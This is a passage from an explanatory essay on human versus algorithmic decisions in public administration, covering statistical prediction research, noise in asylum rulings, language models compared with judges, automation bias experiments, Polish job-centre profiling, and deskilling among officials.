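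How much Smith's standard excludes depends on why caring matters. If caring matters because an official who cares will ring the surgery about the tablets, a machine that prompts the same call without caring does as well for Mrs Novak. If caring matters in itself, no improvement in the machine's decisions would be enough to meet the standard. The standard also excludes an official who clears forty files a day without caring about any of them.

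## How human decisions compare with formulas and language models

Officials who care about every claimant can still decide many cases wrongly. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Newer experiments give judges and language models the same cases. These comparisons are the strongest argument against relying on human judgement, though most concern predictions or court disputes, not claims like Mrs Novak's.

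### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, Burgess took 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly more accurate than the count about who would succeed on parole but much less accurate about who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of human judgement with a formula (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

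The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the evidence in the same way every time. The statistical method did at least as well in every study. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

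Meehl studied how best to combine evidence once it has been collected. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy used a scale that added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists who discussed the cases at a conference identified 52%. A home-care formula could likewise include a visitor's rating of how steadily Mrs Novak gets in and out of the bath. Meehl's finding is therefore compatible with sending a visitor, but it is an argument against letting her combine the evidence in her head afterwards.

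*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction, by formula, was on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. In an earlier summary of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one method only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. They had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

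Nearly half the studies were therefore ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. An agency that wants claimants to be able to talk to a person might count ties in favour of human decisions.

Grove and Meehl reject the common objection that group statistics don't apply to an individual such as Mrs Novak. They give the example of a patient who asks how often an operation kills people. Nobody would accept the answer that the patient is unique and percentages are irrelevant. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing the right statistic is difficult, because a person belongs to many groups at once. Women over 80, people with arthritis and people who fell twice last winter all have different rates of serious accidents, and somebody has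 to decide which rate to use for Mrs Novak. An official who relies on experience has the same problem, since experience also consists of other people's cases.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, a formula predicts with a probability of 0.9 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Similarly, a rule that counts only falls may fail to account for a claimant who sleeps in an armchair because she can no longer undress.

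Very few facts justify overriding a formula as clearly as a broken leg does. Suppose a formula gets 80 of every 100 grant-or-refuse decisions right, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The formula starts out four times as likely to be right as wrong, and overriding it helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A detail in the file therefore justifies an override only if it is more than four times as common among claims the formula gets wrong as among claims it gets right, or more than nine times as common if the formula is right 90% of the time. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a nervous manner on the telephone almost certainly does not, although it may make a strong impression on the official who took the call.

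Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones. This happens partly because almost every file contains something unusual, and partly because officials seldom find out how their exceptions turned out. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians who believe the research does not apply to them may be better than the formula, but that nobody is entitled to assume so without a record of their past predictions and results, which would take a clerk little time to keep.

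### Noise and the asylum lottery

Even a simple formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same facts, whereas a person weighs them differently depending on tiredness, mood and the case they handled before. Grove and Meehl cite evidence that formulas do remarkably well even with equal or randomly scrambled weights.

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised that word for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Noise differs from bias, which is an average error in one direction. Suppose Mrs Novak needs seven hours of care a week, and three officials who assess her separately award four, seven and ten hours. Their average is correct, so they have no bias overall, but she will get three hours too few if the first official decides her case.

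Statisticians often measure error by squaring each mistake and averaging the squares. For these officials the squares are 9, 0 and 9, so the average is 6. This average always equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the noise. A formula that gives everyone like Mrs Novak five hours has no noise and a bias of two hours, so its average squared error is 4. That is lower than the officials' error, even though the formula leaves every such claimant two hours short.

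Asylum decisions in the United States provide strong evidence of noise in adjudication. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers on applicants from eleven countries, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of being granted asylum by one judge and an 88% chance with another. A clerk assigned the cases at random, so differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain gaps of that size. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous career.

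Figures like these can establish a minimum number of mistakes, although they cannot show which judge was right. Suppose the two Miami judges each heard 100 similar claims, and every claim had one correct answer. If 40 of each hundred applicants qualified, the strict judge wrongly refused at least 35 and the lenient judge wrongly accepted at least 48, for a total of at least 83 errors. If 60 qualified, the minimums are 55 and 28, which also add up to 83. The total cannot be lower for any number of qualified applicants.

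The disparities persisted after 2007. TRAC, a non-partisan project that analyses US government records, describes how decisions also changed over time in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Judges denied asylum in 94% of cases in June 2026, whereas they had granted it in more than half of cases earlier in Joe Biden's presidency. During the 2025 and 2026 financial years, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equivalent to 38% of the bench at the start. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three quarters became stricter, by an average of 33 percentage points. TRAC warns that denial rates also depend on policy and on which cases reach a judge.

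An average of 94% leaves little room for judges to differ, so noise within a single month has probably fallen. This does not mean the decisions are more accurate. An applicant's chances now depend more on the year of the hearing and less on which judge hears the case, and comparing judges at a single point in time would not show this.

*Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and more independent appeals. It does not propose imposing quotas on judges or replacing them with a formula. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, also cautioned against drastic remedies in his reply, which Washington University in St. Louis describes in *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

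### Failings in administration

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022), a legal analysis of when agencies should automate, extends the case from individual decision-makers to whole organisations. Individual officials have limited memories, get tired, favour information that confirms what they already believe and show racial and gender bias. Results in disability claims differ markedly depending on which official decides the claim. Groups often make their members' errors worse and add problems such as groupthink, in which a wish for agreement suppresses dissent, and social loafing, in which people make less effort because others share the work. One of the paper's examples is the 1986 decision by tired managers, under pressure from one another, to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather.

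A list of human failings does not establish that a particular program fails less often, so Coglianese and Lai go too far when they write that such limits "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools". They acknowledge this when they advise agencies to compare each tool with the officials it would replace. The evidence on groups also counts both for and against automation. One official usually decides a claim like Mrs Novak's, but a committee would choose the formula, set its threshold and decide whether to believe complaints about it. Groupthink in that committee would affect every claimant at once. But if somebody finds a fault, correcting one program is easier than retraining a thousand officials.

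### Bail decisions in New York

Coglianese and Lai also cite the best-known comparison from a courtroom, which is now a historical result. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* in 2018, using New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. A judge had to decide whether each defendant would await trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained a program to predict who would fail to appear in court and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had decided who went to jail. As Coglianese and Lai report, jailing could have fallen by up to 42% with no rise in crime, or crime could have fallen substantially with no more people in jail. ("Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear.)

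Simulating such a policy is hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Suppose judges jail defendants who behave wildly at the hearing, and the records do not mention behaviour. The released defendants are then calmer than jailed defendants with identical records, so a program that learns from the released ones will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

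Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They had the program select which of these to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the program's results with that judge's without guessing what any jailed person would have done. Mrs Novak's authority would have similar gaps in its data, because if she gets a carer and does not fall, nobody learns whether she would have fallen without one.

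The other difficulty is that judges may have aims besides avoiding the predicted outcome. A judge who releases a mother with a poor record may know that she is a risk but be thinking of her children, so it would be wrong to count the decision as a bad prediction. The researchers repeated the analysis with other outcomes, including violent crime, and with limits on the racial make-up of the jailed group, and the program still did better. But such checks cannot account for aims that nobody recorded. Acting on a humane aim could also be unlawful, since New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

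### Language models and judges on the same case

Formulas need somebody to turn a case into numbers first, whereas a language model can read the same papers as a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. A general was appealing his conviction for helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

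The experiment had four versions, which varied whether an earlier ruling required that proof and whether the general regretted the violence or publicly mocked the tribunal. His attitude had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges tended to favour the remorseful general and to discount the earlier ruling. Law students and GPT-4o followed the ruling and gave less weight to his character. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide as experienced judges do.

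The case in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a car accident that severely injured a passenger, was more routine than a war crimes appeal. The court had valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In half the versions, the case was heard in Wyoming, where a strict rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it was heard in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied which state was the accident site and which was the home state, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

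Sixty-one federal judges took part in the original experiment. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each of the eight versions 25 times and then tried other models.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

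Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on any of the models. The judges seem instead to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, whatever they thought of her. Other judges made clear mistakes, most often about which state the passenger lived in.

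Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, so a judge who gave most weight to the accident may have been using the freedom the standard allows. The Wyoming rule allows no such freedom, and judges followed it about 77% of the time, averaged over its four versions, compared with about 45% for the standard. GPT-5 therefore did better even where the answer was beyond dispute, though by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures. Two thirds of the judges broke the Wyoming rule in the version where it cut a sympathetic passenger's damages, while none did when the driver was the sympathetic one. Only about eight judges saw each version, so this contrast is only a hint that sympathy mattered when it coincided with dislike of the cap.

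GPT-4.1 scored 50%, following the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. An official checking only for consistency would have found no problem, even though it got every Wyoming case wrong. GPT-5, by contrast, applied the standard without being given weights for the various connections. A language model can evidently exercise at least some of the judgement that a loose standard requires and expected-utility arithmetic leaves out.

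The test favoured machines more than an agency's work would. Another judge had already established the facts, whereas much of the work in a benefit claim is finding them. The human judges had 50 minutes, no clerks and no colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that running one model 25 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 25 people. They checked whether GPT-5's training data might have included the experiment. The model could not identify the source of the materials and several times confidently attributed them to Cass Sunstein.

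*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. In each case, a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. People balanced the two, whereas models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules. Asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

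One line in an agency's prompt could therefore decide every claim in which the guidance conflicts with what seems fair. A model told to apply the guidance on falls might well refuse the woman in the armchair, even if its summary mentioned the armchair. Aristotle used the word equity for correcting a general rule in an unusual case. These models may be able to do this when told to, but they may not combine it with respect for the rule. Katz and Zamir tested models from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may differ. However, the most capable models Posner and Saran tested were also the most faithful to the formal law, which gives some reason to expect that later models will behave similarly.

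Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models than in people, but that may not hold for every question. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who repeatedly asked several older models which party should win a legal dispute. Some models changed their answer on up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The closest test to agency work that Posner and Saran describe in *Judge AI* is a 2024 study by John Nay and colleagues. The best model correctly answered roughly 70% of multiple-choice questions on the US tax code and 90% of those on Treasury regulations, but many claims have no answer key.

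### Where the right answer is disputed

Burgess could check his predictions by waiting to see who broke parole, and a decision under the Wyoming rule can be checked immediately because the rule specifies the state. In both cases, a comparison can show which method is more accurate, and an agency that ignored a clear result would be accepting avoidable errors that harm its claimants. Agencies make many decisions that can be checked like this, such as whether a claimant's savings are below the limit.

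Later events would not settle whether someone who dresses slowly, with dizzy spells, "manages safely". If Mrs Novak fell next month, that would be evidence about her risk, but not about how much risk the statute tolerates. Comparing decisions can still expose some faults in such cases. If the result changes when the same file carries a different surname, or when a different official decides the case, something has gone wrong whichever result is right.

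Agreement with past decisions cannot show which decider is better, even if those decisions are treated as the correct answers. A program that refused every Colombian applicant would have agreed with the strict Miami judge in 95% of cases and with the lenient one in 12%. Its score would measure how closely it matched a particular judge. The average across all judges would be no better a standard, because it changed so much between 2021 and 2026.

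Legal scholars disagree about what makes a good decision even when the text of the law is clear. Formalists hold that a judge should apply the law as written. Legal realists observe that judges often depart from it for reasons of justice or policy, and some realists think this improves the law. On that view, GPT-5's perfect score might count against it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports a lecture in which Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The realist defence of departing from rules is harder to make for a benefits office. A judge who departs from a rule usually has to publish reasons, which other courts can adopt or reject, but an official's quiet exception for one claimant does nothing for the next claimant with the same problem.

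An agency could have several experienced officials decide the same claims separately to see how often they agree. If nearly all of them agree on a claim, their answer is a reasonable benchmark for a formula or a language model, unless they all make the same mistake. If they split evenly on the same evidence, testing more models will not reveal the correct answer. A model's accuracy on those claims is undefined until somebody with authority over the statute defines "safely".

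## How officials use a machine's recommendation

When software advises and an official decides, the quality of the decision depends partly on when the official follows the recommendation. Suppose the software recommends refusing Mrs Novak's claim, although the doctor's letter about her dizzy spells is a reason to grant it.

### Telling the errors apart

An official shows automation bias if she follows the recommendation despite the letter. She may read the letter and discount it, or she may never open it because the recommendation seems to settle the matter. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. An official who thinks that claimants from Mrs Novak's neighbourhood exaggerate might accept the recommendation to refuse her claim but override the same recommendation for someone from elsewhere. Algorithm aversion, the opposite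 error to automation bias, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Researchers cannot tell these errors from good judgement by measuring how often officials agree with their software, because careful and deferential officials both agree with it when it is right. Experimenters therefore need advice that is sometimes wrong, or that at least conflicts with other evidence. They also need a comparison group that gets the same advice from a human expert, because a person who follows a bad score from a machine might follow a bad score from anyone. To detect selective adherence, they change only the person the advice is about.

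According to *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), experiments in research on American courts mostly compared people who saw a risk score with people who saw no advice, and included no evidence that contradicted the score. Some of the research still suggested selective adherence. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, laypeople followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Megan Stevenson found a similar pattern in Kentucky's court records, where judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants.

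### School boards in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed three experiments to fill these gaps. Participants played members of a Dutch school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. The scenario was loosely based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation. Ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards, so the participants in the first two experiments were members of the public.

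Each participant saw a table with a human resources officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. The assessment was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the 4 never went to the teacher with the negative assessment, so participants had to choose between following the score and following the written assessment. Half of them read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

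| Date and participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In all three experiments, the great majority of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Citizens were about equally likely to follow the score whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so a smaller automation bias could have gone unnoticed.

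Participants may have rejected the scores too readily. As with Meehl's broken leg, if a score really is right 95% of the time, overriding it is justified only by evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the score is wrong as when it is right. One officer's opinion of a teacher may well be weaker evidence than that. But the citizens rejected the consultants' scores as often as the algorithm's, so they were not showing algorithm aversion.

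The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor. The government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the civil servants were reacting to the scandal and had no general distrust of algorithms.

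The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For half of the participants, the teacher with the score of 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the other half, she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she was called El Amrani. This is the study's main evidence for selective adherence, and it is fairly weak. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Their dismissal rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores. The difference between these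 two increases could be due to chance, but the figures do not support the fear that a machine's apparent neutrality makes people act more freely on their prejudices.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing 8.3% of the low-scoring teachers with Dutch names and 5.0% of those called El Amrani. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have wanted to look fair, since they belonged to a survey panel run by a government-owned organisation.

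These experiments show that people do not automatically follow a score when clear evidence against it appears beside it. However, each participant made a single hypothetical decision, had no backlog and did not have to justify departing from the score. An official who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations might respond differently to the next one, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge.

### Front-line workers and the Polish job centres

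Interviews with front-line public employees also suggest that deference to algorithmic tools is rare. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that employees most often combined the tools with their own judgement, and next most often ignored them. Five things seemed to influence their approach: how well they understood the tool, what they thought of human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had a chance to modify it, and whether it matched their expectations. These findings rely on self-reports, however, and someone who skims the file, finds nothing alarming and accepts the score may sincerely describe this as using her judgement.

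Records from Poland's job centres appear to contradict Snow's interviews. Between 2014 and 2019, a computer program sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the program added up points for the answers to 24 questions and put people with more than 22 points in the second profile and those with more than 59 in the third. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which in practice excluded them from most employment programmes.

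Counsellors could change the program's result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would change one or two results. About half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a result at least once, so many knew how to but rarely did.

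This does not establish that the counsellors had automation bias. If the program had put 1 person in 200 in the wrong profile, a rate of 0.58% could have been about right. If it had put 1 in 5 in the wrong profile, the counsellors would have left nearly all of its mistakes uncorrected. Nobody had inserted known errors to test the counsellors, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the program was usually right or the counsellors were deferring to it.

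Counsellors who wanted a different result could also get it by choosing a different answer for the unemployed person, and the software would not record an override. Sixteen of the 24 answers came from an interview, in which the counsellor asked open questions and then chose from a list of options that the person could not see. Someone who thought the job centre ought to find them work got 7 points, while someone who thought they had a chance but needed support got none. If a person's other answers came to 55 points, the counsellor's interpretation of that one remark decided between the second profile and the third.

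Counsellors sometimes had to interpret answers because the listed options did not fit. One question about obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness was not among them. For homeless claimants, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, or poor job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. She also said she made sure that homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their score. She was exercising a kind of judgement, but claimants could not see it or appeal against it.

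*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that counsellors were critical of the profiling program but reluctant to override it, partly because they could work around it. Their reluctance is therefore hard to describe as excessive trust in a machine. *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by Jędrzej Niklas, reports that in many offices the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

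### Cognitive surrender

Unlike the Dutch scores and the Polish profiles, language models can give reasons for their answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when those answers are wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from handing over a well-defined task while keeping control of the reasoning, as when someone uses a calculator.

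The three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

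In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

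The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, accuracy in that group fell by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect. Overall, though, people who had the chatbot did better than people working alone, getting about 51% of the puzzles right across its right and wrong answers. On these figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise average accuracy, provided people used it in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational.

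In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Officials rarely get feedback like this. The official who refuses Mrs Novak's claim, for example, does not learn the next day whether the refusal was correct.

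*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong on the questions used, so the effect might be smaller or less harmful with reliable advice. Admitting ignorance is useful in administration because an official who realises that she does not know whether Mrs Novak manages safely can ring the surgery or arrange a visit. She may see no need to if she has a confident recommendation on her screen.

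Participants in the Dutch experiments rejected about nine in ten of the scores that conflicted with the written evidence, while Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason is that the Dutch participants could read the contrary evidence in the next column, whereas people solving a puzzle had to work it out for themselves. The chatbot also explained its answers, and people had chosen to consult it. Neither team varied these features, so their relative importance is unknown. Shaw and Nave had no group that got the same answers from a person, so some of what they call surrender to AI may be ordinary trust in a confident adviser. Their participants were volunteers in a laboratory or online, not officials. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's research as evidence that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation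 do, but seven puzzles are limited support for such a broad claim.

### How deference can grow without a decision

Ordinary features of office work can lead officials to start obeying the software even if their agency never tells them to. The evidence is much better for some of these features than for others.

The most obvious constraint on officials is time. In December 2014, the average Polish profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 13 seconds for each of the 24 questions (about 20 if the counsellor asked only the 16 that the computer could not answer). In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. It is less clear that time pressure makes people more deferential. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants given 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72% against 75%). But a combined analysis of all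 three experiments found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer rather than correct it. Hurried participants corrected only 6% of wrong answers, compared with 20% across all the experiments. Some of them rejected the chatbot's answer but lacked the time to find the right one.

Agencies can also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Polish counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the program's result, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite this requirement as one reason counsellors rarely overrode the program. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. These accounts come from research in the job centres and are plausible, but nobody ran a trial in which only some offices required a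 justification.

Blame and paperwork can lead an official to accept a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks a recommendation has probability *q* of being wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation would bring her blame *a*, overriding a correct one would bring her blame *b*, and writing the justification for an override is a burden *t*. Overriding is better for her personally when *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b* + *t*, or *q* is greater than (*b* + *t*)/(*a* + *b*). If the two kinds of blame are equal and no justification is necessary, she should override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, the threshold rises to 3/4. If the burden of writing the justification is also half as great as the blame for a mistaken acceptance, it rises to 7/8. She would then accept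 a recommended refusal that she thought was 80% likely to be wrong.

This official has read the doctor's letter and believes it, so she doesn't have automation bias. Warning her about the psychology of trust would not help, but requiring her to give reasons when she accepts a recommendation, as well as when she overrides one, might. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, similarly argues that research has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. She groups the influences on Polish caseworkers into four kinds: policy, organisational, professional and technological.

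Making overrides harder can also be useful. Meehl and his colleagues reported that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make more bad corrections than good ones. Having to write down a reason may discourage the weakest corrections. In the Polish arrangement, however, the difficulty of an override depended on the counsellor's workload and her supervisor's temper as much as on the strength of the evidence, and a good correction took as long to type as a bad one.

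Even an official who is willing to override a machine's recommendation can end up deferring to it if they rely on a summary of the case. The Dutch participants rejected the score because they could see the written assessment. If a summary of Mrs Novak's file left out the dizzy spells, an official who relied on it would have no reason to question a refusal. Even the Home Office's asylum caseworkers, who must read all the evidence, may be tempted to read only the AI summary when they are short of time. There is little direct evidence that summaries have this effect. The Polish questionnaire is a partial parallel. Its list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so anyone who later looked only at the recorded answers would not have known that a person was homeless.

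Finally, deference may increase with experience. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials who repeatedly see a system perform well to trust it more, though they did not test this. Managers who see few overrides might take this as proof that the system works and allow less time for each case. Officials who no longer decide cases unaided may also lose some of the skill they need to spot errors. But deference can also decline over time, as it did in Kentucky. After the state made risk scores mandatory for bail decisions in 2011, judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years.

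## Whether people who rely on machines lose the ability to judge

An official who accepts a recommendation to save time may still be able to decide the claim herself, but after some years of doing this she may lose that ability. This worry has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. An official experienced in home-care claims may get worse at deciding them unaided, which is deskilling. A recruit who has only ever worked with the software may never become good at deciding them. An authority may lose the ability to notice that its software is wrong, even if many of its officials are still competent.

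Writers on medical training call the recruit's problem never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed ability that looks like real learning. A recruit whose software counts only falls might come to believe that "managing safely" means not falling. She would then confidently refuse the woman who sleeps in an armchair.

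### Measuring the loss

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give deskilling an exact definition. Their "skilling effect" compares two versions of the same unaided decision. In one, the decision-maker has had a machine's advice in every earlier case and has just lost it. In the other, she has never had it. For a group of officials:

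skilling effect = accuracy now, unaided, after a period of assistance − accuracy now, unaided, had they never had assistance

Suppose an authority switches off its software after two years, and its officials then decide 70% of claims correctly. If they would have decided 75% correctly had they never used the software, the skilling effect is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, or five extra wrong decisions in every hundred. A positive figure would mean that the officials had learned from using the software.

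Comparing officials' accuracy before they started using the software with their accuracy after they stopped gives the wrong answer, and the invented figures below show why.

| | Before the software | Unaided afterwards | Unaided at the same date, never assisted | Change over time | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officials, similar claims | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
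| Experienced officials, claims get harder | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Recruits | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The skilling effect is −0.05 in every row, but the change over time ranges from a large fall to a large rise. Someone who compares only accuracy before and after would blame the software for errors that harder claims would have caused anyway, and would credit it with the recruits' progress, although they would have improved more without it. The skilling effect alone doesn't distinguish losing a skill from failing to acquire one. Only the recruits' starting accuracy shows that their −0.05 is a failure to acquire skill.

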